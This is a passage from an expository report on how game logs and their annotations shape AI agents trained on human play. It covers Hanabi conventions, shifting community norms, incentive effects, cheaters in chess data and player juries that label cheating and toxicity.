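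Other groups have written down their own conventions. Jean-Baptiste's *Convention of Strasbourg // Convention de Strasbourg* presents a system that a group of friends recorded after hundreds of games. On the games site Board Game Arena, players share a help page that they are supposed to change only after discussion. In the site's discussion *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing*, a player called Bobtables objected that the page was teaching beginners conventions that hardly anyone used. The same discussion contains a proposal to remove "chop-focus" from the list because it "was never really a convention", although the H-Group treats it as basic.

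These conventions are not wholly arbitrary. *Turbo v2* promotes its system as stronger than any other well-known two-player system that people can manage, and players may switch for that reason. But a player who switches will do worse until their partner switches too. Chen similarly says of clever hints that even the best one in theory may not be worth giving if it confuses the person who has to interpret it.

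### Stand-in players trained on H-Group games

Testing an AI agent with human partners is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners. They trained behavior clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all following H-Group conventions. They then trained the clones further by having them play with copies of themselves. A KL penalty, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy, penalized departures from human play.

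The clones needed the practice because they were fragile. Before it, the three-player clones scored zero in 71 percent of games among themselves. Practice cut this to 0.3 percent and raised average scores from about 6 to 21, but it also made the clones somewhat worse at predicting human moves. For the two-player versions, accuracy fell from 66–71 percent to 63 percent.

The researchers released 3,079 games for others to train on and kept the stand-ins on their own server, so that nobody could tailor an agent to them. They then tested several agents as partners for the stand-ins:

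| Partner | Human data | Average score, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another stand-in | Full log | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Clone improved by practice | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Agent trained only with itself | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-Group rules | Written rules | 9.9 | 14.6 |
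| DeepSeek-R1 without them | None | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Behavior clone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The low scores may not all come from mismatched conventions, since the clone trained on the released games may simply play badly. A separate experiment isolates the mismatch better by having a new two-player clone practice without the penalty. The new clone became better than the original clone at playing with copies of itself, but it played poorly with the original. It also lost conventions it had shared with people, matching 33 percent of human moves, down from 67.

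Off-Belief Learning, the best newcomer in the two-player games, used no human data. Its training method discourages agents from inventing arbitrary meanings for hints, and its success suggests that a careful player can do well in Hanabi without knowing the local conventions in advance. It scored ten times as much as the simple clone with the stand-ins but was worse at predicting human moves, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy on the log would have picked the weaker partner.

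Written conventions helped the language model DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games but made almost no difference with three players. This is weak evidence about what written rules can do, because the researchers ran only 100 games, gave the model only the first level of the H-Group's system, and mistakenly told it that it had three hint tokens and eight lives instead of the reverse. Newer models may also be much better at using such rules.

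*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, calls the stand-ins "gold-standard" and directs Hanabi researchers to them, although Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them with people. The stand-ins can react to a partner's unusual moves, but they will not learn conventions that the H-Group adopts later. A high score with them shows that an agent can work with one community's habits as recorded in the log.

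People have trouble with unfamiliar partners too. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents did better than human experts when paired with a wide range of Hanabi players. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, had a clear lead when paired with one another. Each group played few games, so the differences are uncertain. The paper notes that many people play mostly with partners they know, which lets them refine their strategies together after games.

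### Newcomers learn and veterans stop

A community can also change because its members change. *No Country for Old Members*, a 2013 study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, tracked the language of two online beer-review communities. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and society, new members first adopted the community's language, then stopped adapting while it continued to change. The point at which they stopped depended on how long they would eventually stay.

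This evidence is about wording in review forums and may not apply to players' conduct in games. If it does, a log could show a large change even though no individual player changed. Suppose Thaw's veterans never learn to drop a torch, but all newcomers do. If newcomers replace 30 percent of the players each year, the share who drop torches will be 30 percent after one year, 51 percent after two and 66 percent after three.

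The change might appear more slowly in the log than among players, because regulars supply so many of the log's lines. If those regulars are mostly veterans, a clone trained on the log will still keep its torch in its pack after most players have started dropping theirs.

Newcomers sometimes change what they find. In *Removing conventions from the help page*, Sammy McSam reports that someone new to Hanabi conventions completely rewrote Board Game Arena's help pages. The rewrite moved the conventions off the main help page, which McSam thought was better for beginners.

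### Talking about cards and leaving early

There is much less direct evidence about how norms of conduct change in games, and most of it is anecdotal. A small example comes from Hanabi on Board Game Arena. The game restricts what players may tell one another, so discussing cards in the chat window can ruin it. The site's help page had a section called "Cheating". In a discussion about revising the page, someone proposed renaming the section "Chat" and explaining how chat can influence players' moves. They argued that players had little incentive to cheat once the site hid their ratings. The later rewrite removed the "Chat" section.

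The change in wording could mean that players had become more relaxed about talking, or that a few volunteers wanted a shorter page. To tell which, a developer would also need to know whether players still complained about people who talked, or still refused to play with them.

After Board Game Arena changed its rules on abandoning games, a player in the thread *Being able to abandon games* asked how others thought Hanabi had changed. The player found the new rules acceptable later in a game, but frustrating when someone had set up a table for a particular convention and an unsuitable player joined. The site asks people to respect the convention the table's creator chose, so players may disagree about whether leaving such a table is reasonable or rude.

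If fewer players quit after a site increases the penalty for quitting, they may not disapprove of quitting any more than before. Server logs also don't record some disapproval. In a January 2024 discussion titled *ELO System Updates*, one Hanabi player described keeping private notes on other players' typical mistakes and how "bad" they were. Someone who used such notes to avoid certain partners would be punishing them, but the server would not record why.

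### Which date's norms should an AI follow?

An AI agent should usually follow the conventions its current partners use, because an old signal is useless if nobody understands it any more. The agent can ask its partners which system they are using, read the current rules, or watch how they respond to the first few hints. Logs of old games are still useful if the agent meets people who play the old way.

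Changes in norms are harder to handle than changes in conventions, because norms do more than help players match one another. Suppose Thaw's players found it funny to rob beginners in the first year, but by the third year they refused to trade with anyone who did it. A model trained equally on all three years might learn to rob beginners now and then, which would satisfy neither the first-year players nor the third-year ones. The third year would be the better guide because it reflects what the players had learned, which treating the change as noise would discard. They may have noticed that beginners like P650 quit after a robbery and that the island was emptying, which would make the new norm a practical improvement, or they may have begun to take the beginners' side, which would make it a moral one.

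A newer norm is not necessarily better. Critics of the old norm may have won the argument, but it's also possible that critics of the new one left, or that a persistent minority wore everyone else down. In the naming experiments, the new name replaced the old one without being any better. If Thaw's norms had changed in the opposite direction, from protecting beginners to laughing at them, an agent that always followed the latest norm would have laughed at them too.

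A developer therefore needs evidence about why the norm changed. Comparing the same players before and after would show whether they changed their behavior or whether the people who disagreed had left. Players who had lived under both norms could explain which they preferred, and beginners could describe what they had lost to robbery. Hanabi players can test a new convention by counting perfect scores, but there is no similar score for how to treat a beginner. The developer still has to decide which reasons are good, and should record the norm's date and source so that others can challenge the choice later.

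The choice can also affect what the players do next. If a quarter of the island's players were unlabeled clones trained on the first year's log, the clones would act like the confederates in the naming game and keep robbing beginners no matter how many people refused to trade with them. That could lead the human players to resume a habit they had deliberately given up.

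## What ranks, prizes, cheating and payment do to play

Thaw's owner could also bring back robbery without clones by ranking players each week by how much food they hold. Most games reward even unpaid play with points, ranks, badges or an audience. Suppose that 40 percent of players rob sleepers in an ordinary week and 60 percent in a ranked one. A model trained on the ranked week would learn the higher rate, and the line at 20:58:40 would not show that P417 was trying to rank higher.

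Incentive contamination is the change in players' recorded behavior caused by points, ranks, prizes or payment. Whether it matters depends on how the data will be used. Someone building an opponent for ranked games needs data from ranked play, but a developer who wants to know how players treat strangers would do better to hide the ranking from a random half of them and compare the two halves.

### Why agreement rewards obvious words

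The ESP Game, Luis von Ahn's image-labeling game, is the best-studied case of a scoring rule that shapes the data even when everyone plays honestly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) describes its rules. Two strangers who can't communicate type words for an image, and the first word that both type becomes its label. Each pair has two and a half minutes for 15 images and gets the same number of points for every match, with bonuses after five, ten and fifteen matches. A scoreboard lists the top players. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels.

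Suppose the image shows an oak, and 80 percent of players would type "tree" but only 10 percent would type "oak". Both words are correct and earn the same points, but "tree" is eight times as likely to match, so even a botanist who wants a high score will type "tree". The time limit makes "oak" even less attractive. A pair that wants to finish all 15 images has ten seconds for each, and *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) reports that players took about five seconds per word. A player who starts with "oak" therefore spends half the available time on a word that probably won't match.

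Jain and Parkes prove a general version of this. In their model, each player first chooses how much effort to make. A low-effort player thinks only of the most common words that fit the image, while a high-effort player draws on all the words that fit. Each player then chooses the order in which to type the words. Players prefer an early match to a late one and don't care which word produces it.

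Under these assumptions, when both players make little effort and type their most common words first, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds however much they value speed, and for any word frequencies except when all words are equally common. Low effort is also the best response to a partner who makes a high effort but still types common words first.

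### A program that ignored the picture

The game uses a list of taboo words to prevent obvious labels from being repeated. Once players have agreed on "tree", the game can forbid it, so later pairs have to find another word. Robertson and colleagues tested how well this worked in Google's version of the game by writing a program that played with human partners using only the taboo words, without the image.

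The program chose its words by estimating how likely each candidate t was to be the next label, given the set T of taboo words:

P(t | T) ∝ P(t) × Π P(s | t)

Here P(t) is how common t is among all labels, and P(s | t) is how often the word s was already on an image's list when players added t. The product runs over every taboo word s. The researchers also adjusted the estimates for rare pairs of words. In one game the taboo words were "car" and "suv". The program tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then "truck", which matched.

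Over 205 games, the program matched its partner on 69 percent of 1,335 images. Its only clue to what an image showed was the list of taboo words, which was meant to push players beyond obvious answers. It matched on 81 percent of the 1,105 images with at least one taboo word, which implies that it matched on only about one in ten of the rest.

The list had other limits. Players got around it with near-synonyms, so 81 percent of the images labeled "guy" were also labeled "man". More than a tenth of all taboo words were colors. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each label was in bits, using −log₂ p, where p is the probability their model gave it. The first label on an image averaged 9.2 bits, or a chance of about 1 in 590, and the fifth averaged 7.5 bits, or about 1 in 180. Each new label therefore added less information than the one before, even though the game had ruled out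 more words.

Players did think of more informative words. When someone typed several words for an image, the first averaged 8.7 bits of information and the fifth and later ones averaged 11.7. But the game moved on as soon as a pair agreed, so these later words seldom became labels. The researchers stress that none of the labels was wrong, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have found no problem.

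Google tried to encourage specific words by awarding 50 to 150 points for a match, but this made little difference to the best strategy. When the researchers had the program maximize points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95 percent of the time. They proposed awarding points in proportion to −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the image's existing labels. "Red" would then earn little for an image already labeled "sunset" and "sky", but more for one labeled "face" and "nose".

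Jain and Parkes show that a rule like that can work in theory. If players prefer rarer matches and stop caring about speed, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium. High effort is part of that equilibrium if word frequencies roughly follow the pattern found in English and each rarer word is worth a fixed number of points more than the last. But the designer would have to know which words fit an image before the players had supplied them. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some of the points later, after more people have played. *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (2021) describes another solution, a variant called KissKissBan in which a third player chooses the taboo words and tries to stop the other two from agreeing.

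### When payment helps and when it hurts

A company can award points for free, and replacing them with money may improve the data only if the payment is large enough. In one experiment from *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), students took an IQ test for a fixed fee, and some also earned money for each correct answer. Students offered a small amount per answer scored worse than those who received only the fixed fee, while students offered a larger amount scored better.

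Decision Science News quotes a comparison in which the median student paid 0.1 shekels per correct answer got 24 right, while the median student paid one shekel got 37 right. That 13-answer difference equals the gap between the first and third quartiles among students paid one shekel, so differences between people mattered about as much as differences in pay.

The other experiment involved 180 Israeli pupils who went from house to house in pairs, collecting for charity. According to Zviran's summary, unpaid pupils did best, but among paid pupils, higher pay led to better results. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) report that Gneezy and Rustichini favored the explanation that people treat a payment rule as a signal of what the activity is for. Pupils who earn a commission may start to think of collecting as a badly paid job, and students offered a tiny sum may conclude that an answer isn't worth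 much thought.

In 2009 Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Higher pay led workers to do more work, but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them further. Paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than paying for each item.

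Bonuses for good work have had mixed results. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses improved quality on some tasks, those where trying harder leads to better answers. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a bonus did not by itself affect quality or effort, but changing it between two similar tasks affected both. Workers seem to have judged the second bonus against the first.

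The experiments suggest that not paying people for results is better than paying them a trivial amount, and can be better than paying them a larger amount when they are working for a good cause. Paying for results is better when the payment is substantial and extra effort produces more correct answers.

These experiments are only weak evidence about gameplay, because they measured how much people did and how well, and didn't test whether people who are paid to play behave as they would for fun. If Thaw's owner paid for each encounter, players would have a reason to hurry from one stranger to the next, and conversations over a shared fire would cost them money. A flat fee for an evening would remove that pressure, but a paid evening would still differ from an ordinary one.

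### Cheats in the log

Ranks and prizes also give people a reason to break the rules. In online chess, the main offense is using an engine, a program that plays far better than any person. Chess.com, which has about 200 million members, closed 148,623 accounts for fair play violations in June 2026, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). In January, it closed the accounts of 0.52 percent of active users for cheating, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026), up from 0.3 percent in an earlier report by TarjeiJS, *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. Either cheating has increased or the site has become better at catching it.

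A cheat's games stay in the log after the cheat is caught. TarjeiJS reports that nearly 40 percent of closed accounts were no more than two weeks old, but the median account had played 52 games. Lichess states that its open database contains every rated game on the site, so researchers who download it will get the cheats' games too.

Cheating also distorts opponents' ratings. Chess.com refunded 46 million rating points in June. A refund corrects a player's current rating, but earlier games may still be recorded with a rating that was too low. A model that takes ratings as input, as Maia-2 does, would then learn to associate the player's moves with a lower skill level.

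Other kinds of cheating make it unclear who was playing. A strong player may open a second account to get easier opponents, and the log will then contain expert play under a beginner's rating. A player may also pay a better one to raise their account's rank, which is called boosting. The account's history then mixes two people's habits, which could ruin a model of an individual built from only 20 games. A bot that collects rewards while its owner is away has the same effect. Bots also appear outside competitive games, and researchers had to screen them out of the Moral Machine data.

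Chess.com's monthly totals don't separate second accounts or boosting from engine use, but its prize events provide some evidence. In September 2025 the site required everyone in these events to use software that monitors them through two cameras, a microphone and a view of their desktop. *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* reports that closures of titled players' accounts in prize events then halved. Staff closed six accounts for violations they saw through the software, typically because someone else was playing or a person nearby was helping. Kassa Korley, who wrote the report, works on fair play for Chess.com, so this isn't an independent evaluation. He also mentions that earlier checks had led some players to avoid prize events, so a monitored tournament may produce a cleaner log partly because different people entered it.

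Prizes do not necessarily lead to widespread cheating. *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* examines a regular Chess.com prize event for titled players and compares their moves with formulas based on fast games played in person in 2019. It argues that the results fit honest play, unless widespread cheating is almost exactly offset by an error in the opposite direction.

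### How selecting good games can select cheats

A few cheaters may not matter much in a large log, but developers often keep only the best play. Jelley and colleagues, for example, trained their *Bleeding Edge* agent further on successful runs. Because cheating helps players win, this kind of selection can make cheaters a much larger share of the training data.

Suppose that honest chess players choose the engine's preferred move 50 percent of the time, and cheats choose it 95 percent of the time. If cheats play 5 percent of the games, and all games have the same number of moves, the average for the whole log is

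0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 95 ≈ 52 percent

A developer would hardly notice the difference. Now suppose that the log contains 1,000 games and the developer keeps the 100 with the highest scores. If 30 of the cheats' 50 games make the cut, cheats account for 30 percent of what remains, and the average becomes

0.70 × 50 + 0.30 × 95 ≈ 64 percent

The developer might conclude that good players think more like engines than other people do. A model trained on the selected games would copy their mixture of honest and engine-assisted play and would probably play better, so the filter would look successful in a test of strength. Honest players probably also match the engine more often in their best games, which would further raise the rate of matches and make cheats harder to identify.

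The same thing could happen in Thaw. A player who runs a program that reveals where everyone is sleeping will find more food and survive longer. If a developer selects the longest-surviving players to learn good judgment from them, the selection will favor cheaters, who didn't need good judgment to survive.

The obvious precaution is to remove players who match the engine suspiciously often. But as *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes, real cheats often use an engine for as few moves as possible to avoid detection. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) tested a monitoring method on a simulated cheat of this kind, who consulted an engine only in the hardest positions. Over a match of 40 games, the chance of detecting the cheat was:

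| Engine moves per game | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer (about one move in eight) | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Even 40 games were not enough to expose someone who took help on one move in eight, and many players in a public log have played fewer. A stricter test would catch more cheats but also remove honest players who had a very good week. Developers can reduce the problem by waiting a few months before using a log, then dropping every account the site has closed since. Careful cheats will remain, and their games will be most common among those that a quality filter keeps.

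### When players know they are training an AI

Players may also change their behavior because they know what their game data will be used for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, playing for $1 to $6. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money.

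The effect also lasted. Kool told Government Technology that when participants returned two or three days later, they played much as they had before, although they had learned that they were no longer training an AI.

Their reasons are less clear. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers set up a situation where a calculating player would accept unfair offers, because an AI that learned to accept them could earn the player more later. Participants still rejected the offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people relied on intuition when training an AI rather than planning ahead. Kool has also suggested that the experiments may simply have brought out people's ordinary dislike of unfair offers.

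The altered choices contaminate the data if the goal is to predict what people do when no AI is involved, but a developer who wants to know how an AI should behave might prefer them. P417 may enjoy robbing sleepers and still not want an assistant that robs anyone, and knowing about the training would give P417 a reason to act on what they want from an assistant.

That argument depends on players using their influence well. The ultimatum game has an obvious fair split, but Thaw's players disagree about what is fair. Treiman warned that other people "might have different agendas". A player who resents the company, or who thinks a thieving robot would be funny, could rob every beginner on the island to teach the model to do the same. The experiments show that people will give up money to influence an AI, but they don't show how many would do so to sabotage it.

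The lasting effect also makes the influence of AI training harder to measure. Thaw's owner might announce the training one month, cancel it the next, and compare how the same players behave in each. If players keep their new habits, the comparison will show no effect even though there was one. It would be safer to split players randomly into two groups, remind only one group about AI training just before it plays, and compare the two.

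### Withholding play and selling it

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses interviews to identify "the reluctant data contributor", a type of person who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and had a real choice. One interviewee felt that the only way to opt out was to leave the community. A player who has to accept a game's terms or stop playing is in a similar position, though the interviewees weren't describing games. Medal users, however, can turn off AI training and keep the app.

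Interviews can't show how many players would withdraw, and what people say about privacy is a poor guide to what they do. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people said protecting their data was important but shared it anyway. Those studies suggest that people weigh the benefits of sharing against the drawbacks, and that reminding them of the risks makes them focus less on the benefits. Two games with similar players could therefore have different contributors just because one explains the risks more clearly.

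Payment gives players another reason to share their data, and it can change which players do. BSE Focus' *Where is the incentive sweet spot?* reports that when a reward depends on performance, a larger share of people respond if the reward is larger. Suppose that 60 percent of Thaw's players are raiders, and the owner offers $5 for permission to use their logs. If half of the raiders accept but only a quarter of the others do, raiders will make up 75 percent of the contributors. The offer could equally attract a larger share of the peaceful players. Unpaid requests also affect who takes part, as with the Xbox Insiders who played *Rushes*.

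*New Sony Patent Discusses The Possibility Of AI That Grinds Games* (Parker, 2026) describes a patent application that Sony filed in 2022 and that became public on 23 July 2026. The application proposes training an agent on a person's play so that it can collect money, advance the story or fight a boss for them. A user could also pay for an agent trained on someone else's data, such as a famous player's. The game system receives the payment in the passage Parker quotes, which doesn't mention what the famous player would get. Companies often patent ideas they never use, and Sony has not announced a product.

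If such a market existed, buyers would probably have little interest in ordinary play, so most of the data on sale would come from experts and celebrities. Players who hoped to sell might adopt whatever style fetched the best price, much as the ESP Game's players typed whatever word was most likely to match. An agent that played under its owner's name would also add its actions to the owner's log, and the owner could then sell them as human play.

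Thaw's owner could find out in advance how payment would change the sample, because the server already holds sessions from before anyone mentioned money. If players agreed to a comparison of group averages, the owner could offer randomly chosen groups nothing, $5 or $20 for the use of their logs in training, then compare how often the people who accepted each offer had robbed sleepers in those earlier sessions. A large difference between the groups would mean that the amount offered affected which kinds of players the AI would learn from.

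## Who labels the play, and how well

The line at 20:58:40 in Thaw's log doesn't show why P417 robbed P650 or whether the theft was fair. To learn either, a developer needs annotations, which are labels that someone adds to recorded play.

Some labels are either right or wrong, even if nobody can find out which. P417 either was or wasn't running a program that reveals sleepers. P417 also had some purpose, although perhaps only P417 knows what it was. But whether the theft was acceptable depends on whose standards apply.

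### Asking the players

The player is the obvious person to ask what they were trying to do. SIMA 2 is an agent from Google DeepMind that follows instructions in 3D games, using the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. To train it, the SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) had people play freely and later describe what they had been doing at particular moments in the recording. The team warns that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent", because players wrote them in hindsight.

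A player who wandered into a cave and happened to find iron might describe the recording as "looking for iron". The description fits the recording, but the player didn't go in to find iron. A model trained on many such descriptions would learn to treat lucky outcomes as planned.

The team therefore also recorded people in pairs. One person, the Setter, watched the game and gave live instructions, while the other, the Solver, controlled the character. Each instruction came before the action, so it could have caused the action, but the Setter was now choosing the goal. If a Setter tells P417 to take the sleeper's food, the label "take the sleeper's food" is correct, but the log no longer shows what P417 would have done alone. This method is good for teaching an agent to follow instructions, which was the team's aim, but it reveals little about what players want. The participants were also paid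 for their time, so this was not recreational play.

Gemini, the language model SIMA 2 is built on, also supplied some labels. For a small set of good recordings, it wrote reasoning and dialogue that might have accompanied the player's actions. The team wanted this text to be consistent with the scene and with what the player did, but several reasons can meet that standard. "I need food for tonight" and "P650 had this coming" would both fit the theft in Thaw. An agent can learn to reason about chopping wood from invented thoughts, but those thoughts aren't evidence of why people act.

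What players say during a game is better evidence, because they say it before they know the outcome. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) recorded the speech, screens and key presses of volunteers talking to one another in Minecraft, an open-ended game of building and survival. More than 18,000 people took part, but the median participant recorded one session of about four minutes. The researchers released only the recordings of 232 people who had played for at least five hours.

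The organizers had a language model rate the players' social interactions from transcripts, and rewarded sociable players with extra time to play alone. Players may therefore have said some things just to raise their ratings. The organizers also took strong measures against theft and vandalism, so their recordings would be a poor guide to how often players steal when nobody intervenes.

### Reading button presses from video

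Most gameplay videos online show what happened in the game but not what the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos whose publishers display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. The researchers' software finds this picture by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 templates, then reads the buttons and joysticks frame by frame. The researchers trained the reading step on 8 million artificial frames. They had drawn the controllers in these frames themselves, so they knew the correct readings.

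They then tested the software on recordings of six games for which they had the true inputs. It read the buttons with 96 percent accuracy. For the joysticks it reached an R² of 0.84, meaning its estimates accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in position. The button figure may overstate how well the software works, because most buttons are unpressed most of the time. If a player presses a button in 4 percent of frames, a program that always outputs "not pressed" will also be right 96 percent of the time.

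Other errors arise because the on-screen controller lags slightly behind the real one and because players can reassign their buttons, so the same press may mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another. A model trained on the labels by behavior cloning still learned useful skills. After further training on a game it had not seen, its success rate in combat was 52 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained only on the new game.

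The choice of footage is a bigger problem than the misread buttons for a developer interested in how people behave. The videos come from just 818 creators. The controller display first caught on among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, although casual players now use it too. The dataset covers more than 1,000 games, but 15 of them have over 1,000 hours each, more than a third of the 40,000 hours in total. Action games dominate, and games played with a keyboard, including many strategy games, are scarce.

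The researchers began with 71,000 hours of footage and kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. Without this filter, the model learned to do nothing too often. The filter removed 45 percent of the footage, presumably including much of the time players spent waiting, watching or deciding. A similar filter would remove a Thaw player who spent the night keeping watch over a sleeping stranger, but would probably keep a player who stole.

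### Comparing two recordings

A player's own opinion and a record of their button presses are not enough to establish whether they did a task well. The MineRL BASALT competition set AI agents four Minecraft tasks that are hard to score automatically: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, penning a pair of farm animals, and building a house that matches its village. *BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, includes 3,049 comparisons that 65 paid workers on Mechanical Turk made between attempts at these tasks.

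Each judge watched two videos of the same task, picked the better attempt or called a draw, and explained the choice in writing. The judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human. The researchers excluded judges who answered carelessly, for example by giving the same answer every time. They then turned the choices into ratings, much as a chess site does with wins and losses. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best program 0.73, and an agent that acted at random −1.35.

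The narrower questions explain some of the gap. The best program made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but put them in worse places and took worse pictures. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score badly on everything except avoiding harm, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. If Thaw's developer asked judges only which of two agents did less harm, the judges might choose one that stood still.

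Comparisons like these are easy to make, but they show only which attempt is better, and both may be bad. The same dataset contains nearly 14,000 recordings of people doing the tasks, with an overall success rate of 95 percent. "Success" means that the player chose to end the attempt, instead of dying or running out of time, so it is effectively the player's own opinion that the task was done.

### The League of Legends Tribunal

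Paid judges may not know a game's customs, so some companies have asked players to judge each other. In League of Legends, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Riot Games, which owns the game, opened a "Tribunal" in May 2011, where players judged others who had been reported for offenses such as verbal abuse or dying on purpose to help the enemy. For *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) collected 1.46 million cases, containing 10.9 million reports, from North America, Western Europe and South Korea.

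Players came before the Tribunal only after others had reported them hundreds of times. Riot combined up to five of the reported matches into a case and removed the players' names. Reviewers read the chat, the final scores and the complaints, then voted to punish or pardon. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), about 100 to 150 people voted on each case, and the majority decided. Riot could ban a guilty player for a week, for months or permanently.

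Only people who had played the game enough could vote, so P650 would not have qualified if Thaw had a similar tribunal. The requirement makes sense for some offenses, because it takes experience to tell a saboteur from a bad player. But people who had quit because of the abuse were unlikely to be on the jury, and those who remained may have grown used to it.

The list of offenses also affected the labels. Players could report a teammate as unskilled, but they knew that Riot didn't punish this. Blackburn and Kwak suggest that some reported a punishable offense instead, such as dying on purpose. The jury was supposed to catch these false accusations, but it saw the reports before voting, so its verdicts were not independent of them. Cases with more reports were more likely to end in punishment, perhaps because worse behavior attracts more reports, because reports sway jurors, or both.

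Riot made reviewers wait before voting, limited how many cases they could see in a day and let them skip hard ones. It also scored reviewers on accuracy and ranked them. If "accurate" meant agreeing with the majority, a reviewer who wanted a high rank had a reason to guess how others would vote, as players of the ESP Game guess each other's words.

Riot reported whether a majority, a strong majority or an overwhelming majority backed each verdict, but did not disclose the cut-offs. Blackburn and Kwak trained a program to predict the verdicts. It would rate a randomly chosen punished player as a more likely offender than a randomly chosen pardoned one about 80 percent of the time. The most informative clue was how pleasant the accused player's words were, although the averages barely differed, at 5.73 for punished players and 5.78 for pardoned ones on a scale from 1 to 9.

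The program did best, even on close cases, when Blackburn and Kwak trained it only on verdicts with overwhelming majorities. The close verdicts weren't necessarily mistakes, since players may have really disagreed about some of the conduct.

### Counter-Strike's juries and the program they trained

Whether a player cheated is a question of fact, though reviewers can get it wrong. Valve set up a system called Overwatch for its team shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, in which players watched replays to judge suspected cheaters and other disruptive players. Kotaku Australia quoted Valve as saying that reviewers would be "qualified and experienced members of the community", and understood that several of them would have to agree. Reviewers earned experience points for accurate verdicts, according to Rock Paper Shotgun.

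Valve later used the verdicts to train a cheat detector, VACnet. It examines 140 of a player's shots, including how the player's aim moved from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after it, and estimates how likely a jury would be to convict. It then sends the most suspicious players to Overwatch. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reports, from a 2018 talk by Valve's John McDonald, that juries convicted in 15 to 30 percent of the cases submitted by players and 80 to 95 percent of those from VACnet.

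These numbers show that VACnet was good at predicting jury verdicts, but not how many of the convicted players had cheated or how many cheaters VACnet missed. If juries tended to convict honest players with unusually quick aim, VACnet would learn to send juries more such players, and its conviction rate would rise. According to the abstract of McDonald's (2018) talk, regular retraining let VACnet pick up new kinds of cheating within hours. This means it also quickly learns whatever juries have started to punish, whether or not the juries are right.

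At least one Overwatch juror was a program. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* describes a player's program, trained on past successful reports, that reviewed 14,782 cases in two years. Of these, 14,515 ended in a ban. The article calls this 98 percent figure puzzling, because it seems to imply that the program voted to convict every time. Valve's detector was learning from Overwatch, so some of the seemingly human verdicts it learned from may have come from another program.

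In August 2026 Valve brought the reviews back for a small group of players in the game's successor, Counter-Strike 2. A verdict no longer affects the suspect directly and mainly serves to train VACnet, according to Понікарчик's *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (2026). PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) reports that reviewers now answer four questions about short, suspicious moments: whether the player had help with aiming, saw through walls, used automated jumping or showed signs of being a bot. Specific questions should produce clearer labels than a general verdict of guilt. But if reviewers see only moments that the system has already flagged, they can't label the cheating it misses.

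### What a majority adds

All these juries rely on the idea that several judges are better than one. Take three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, it is right only 80 percent of the time, and adding more judges like them does not improve its accuracy.

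Real juries probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine that one clip in ten misleads everybody, and that on the other nine the judges err independently, just often enough to keep each judge's overall accuracy at 80 percent. The majority would then be right this often:

| Number of judges | All mistakes independent | One clip in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
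| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

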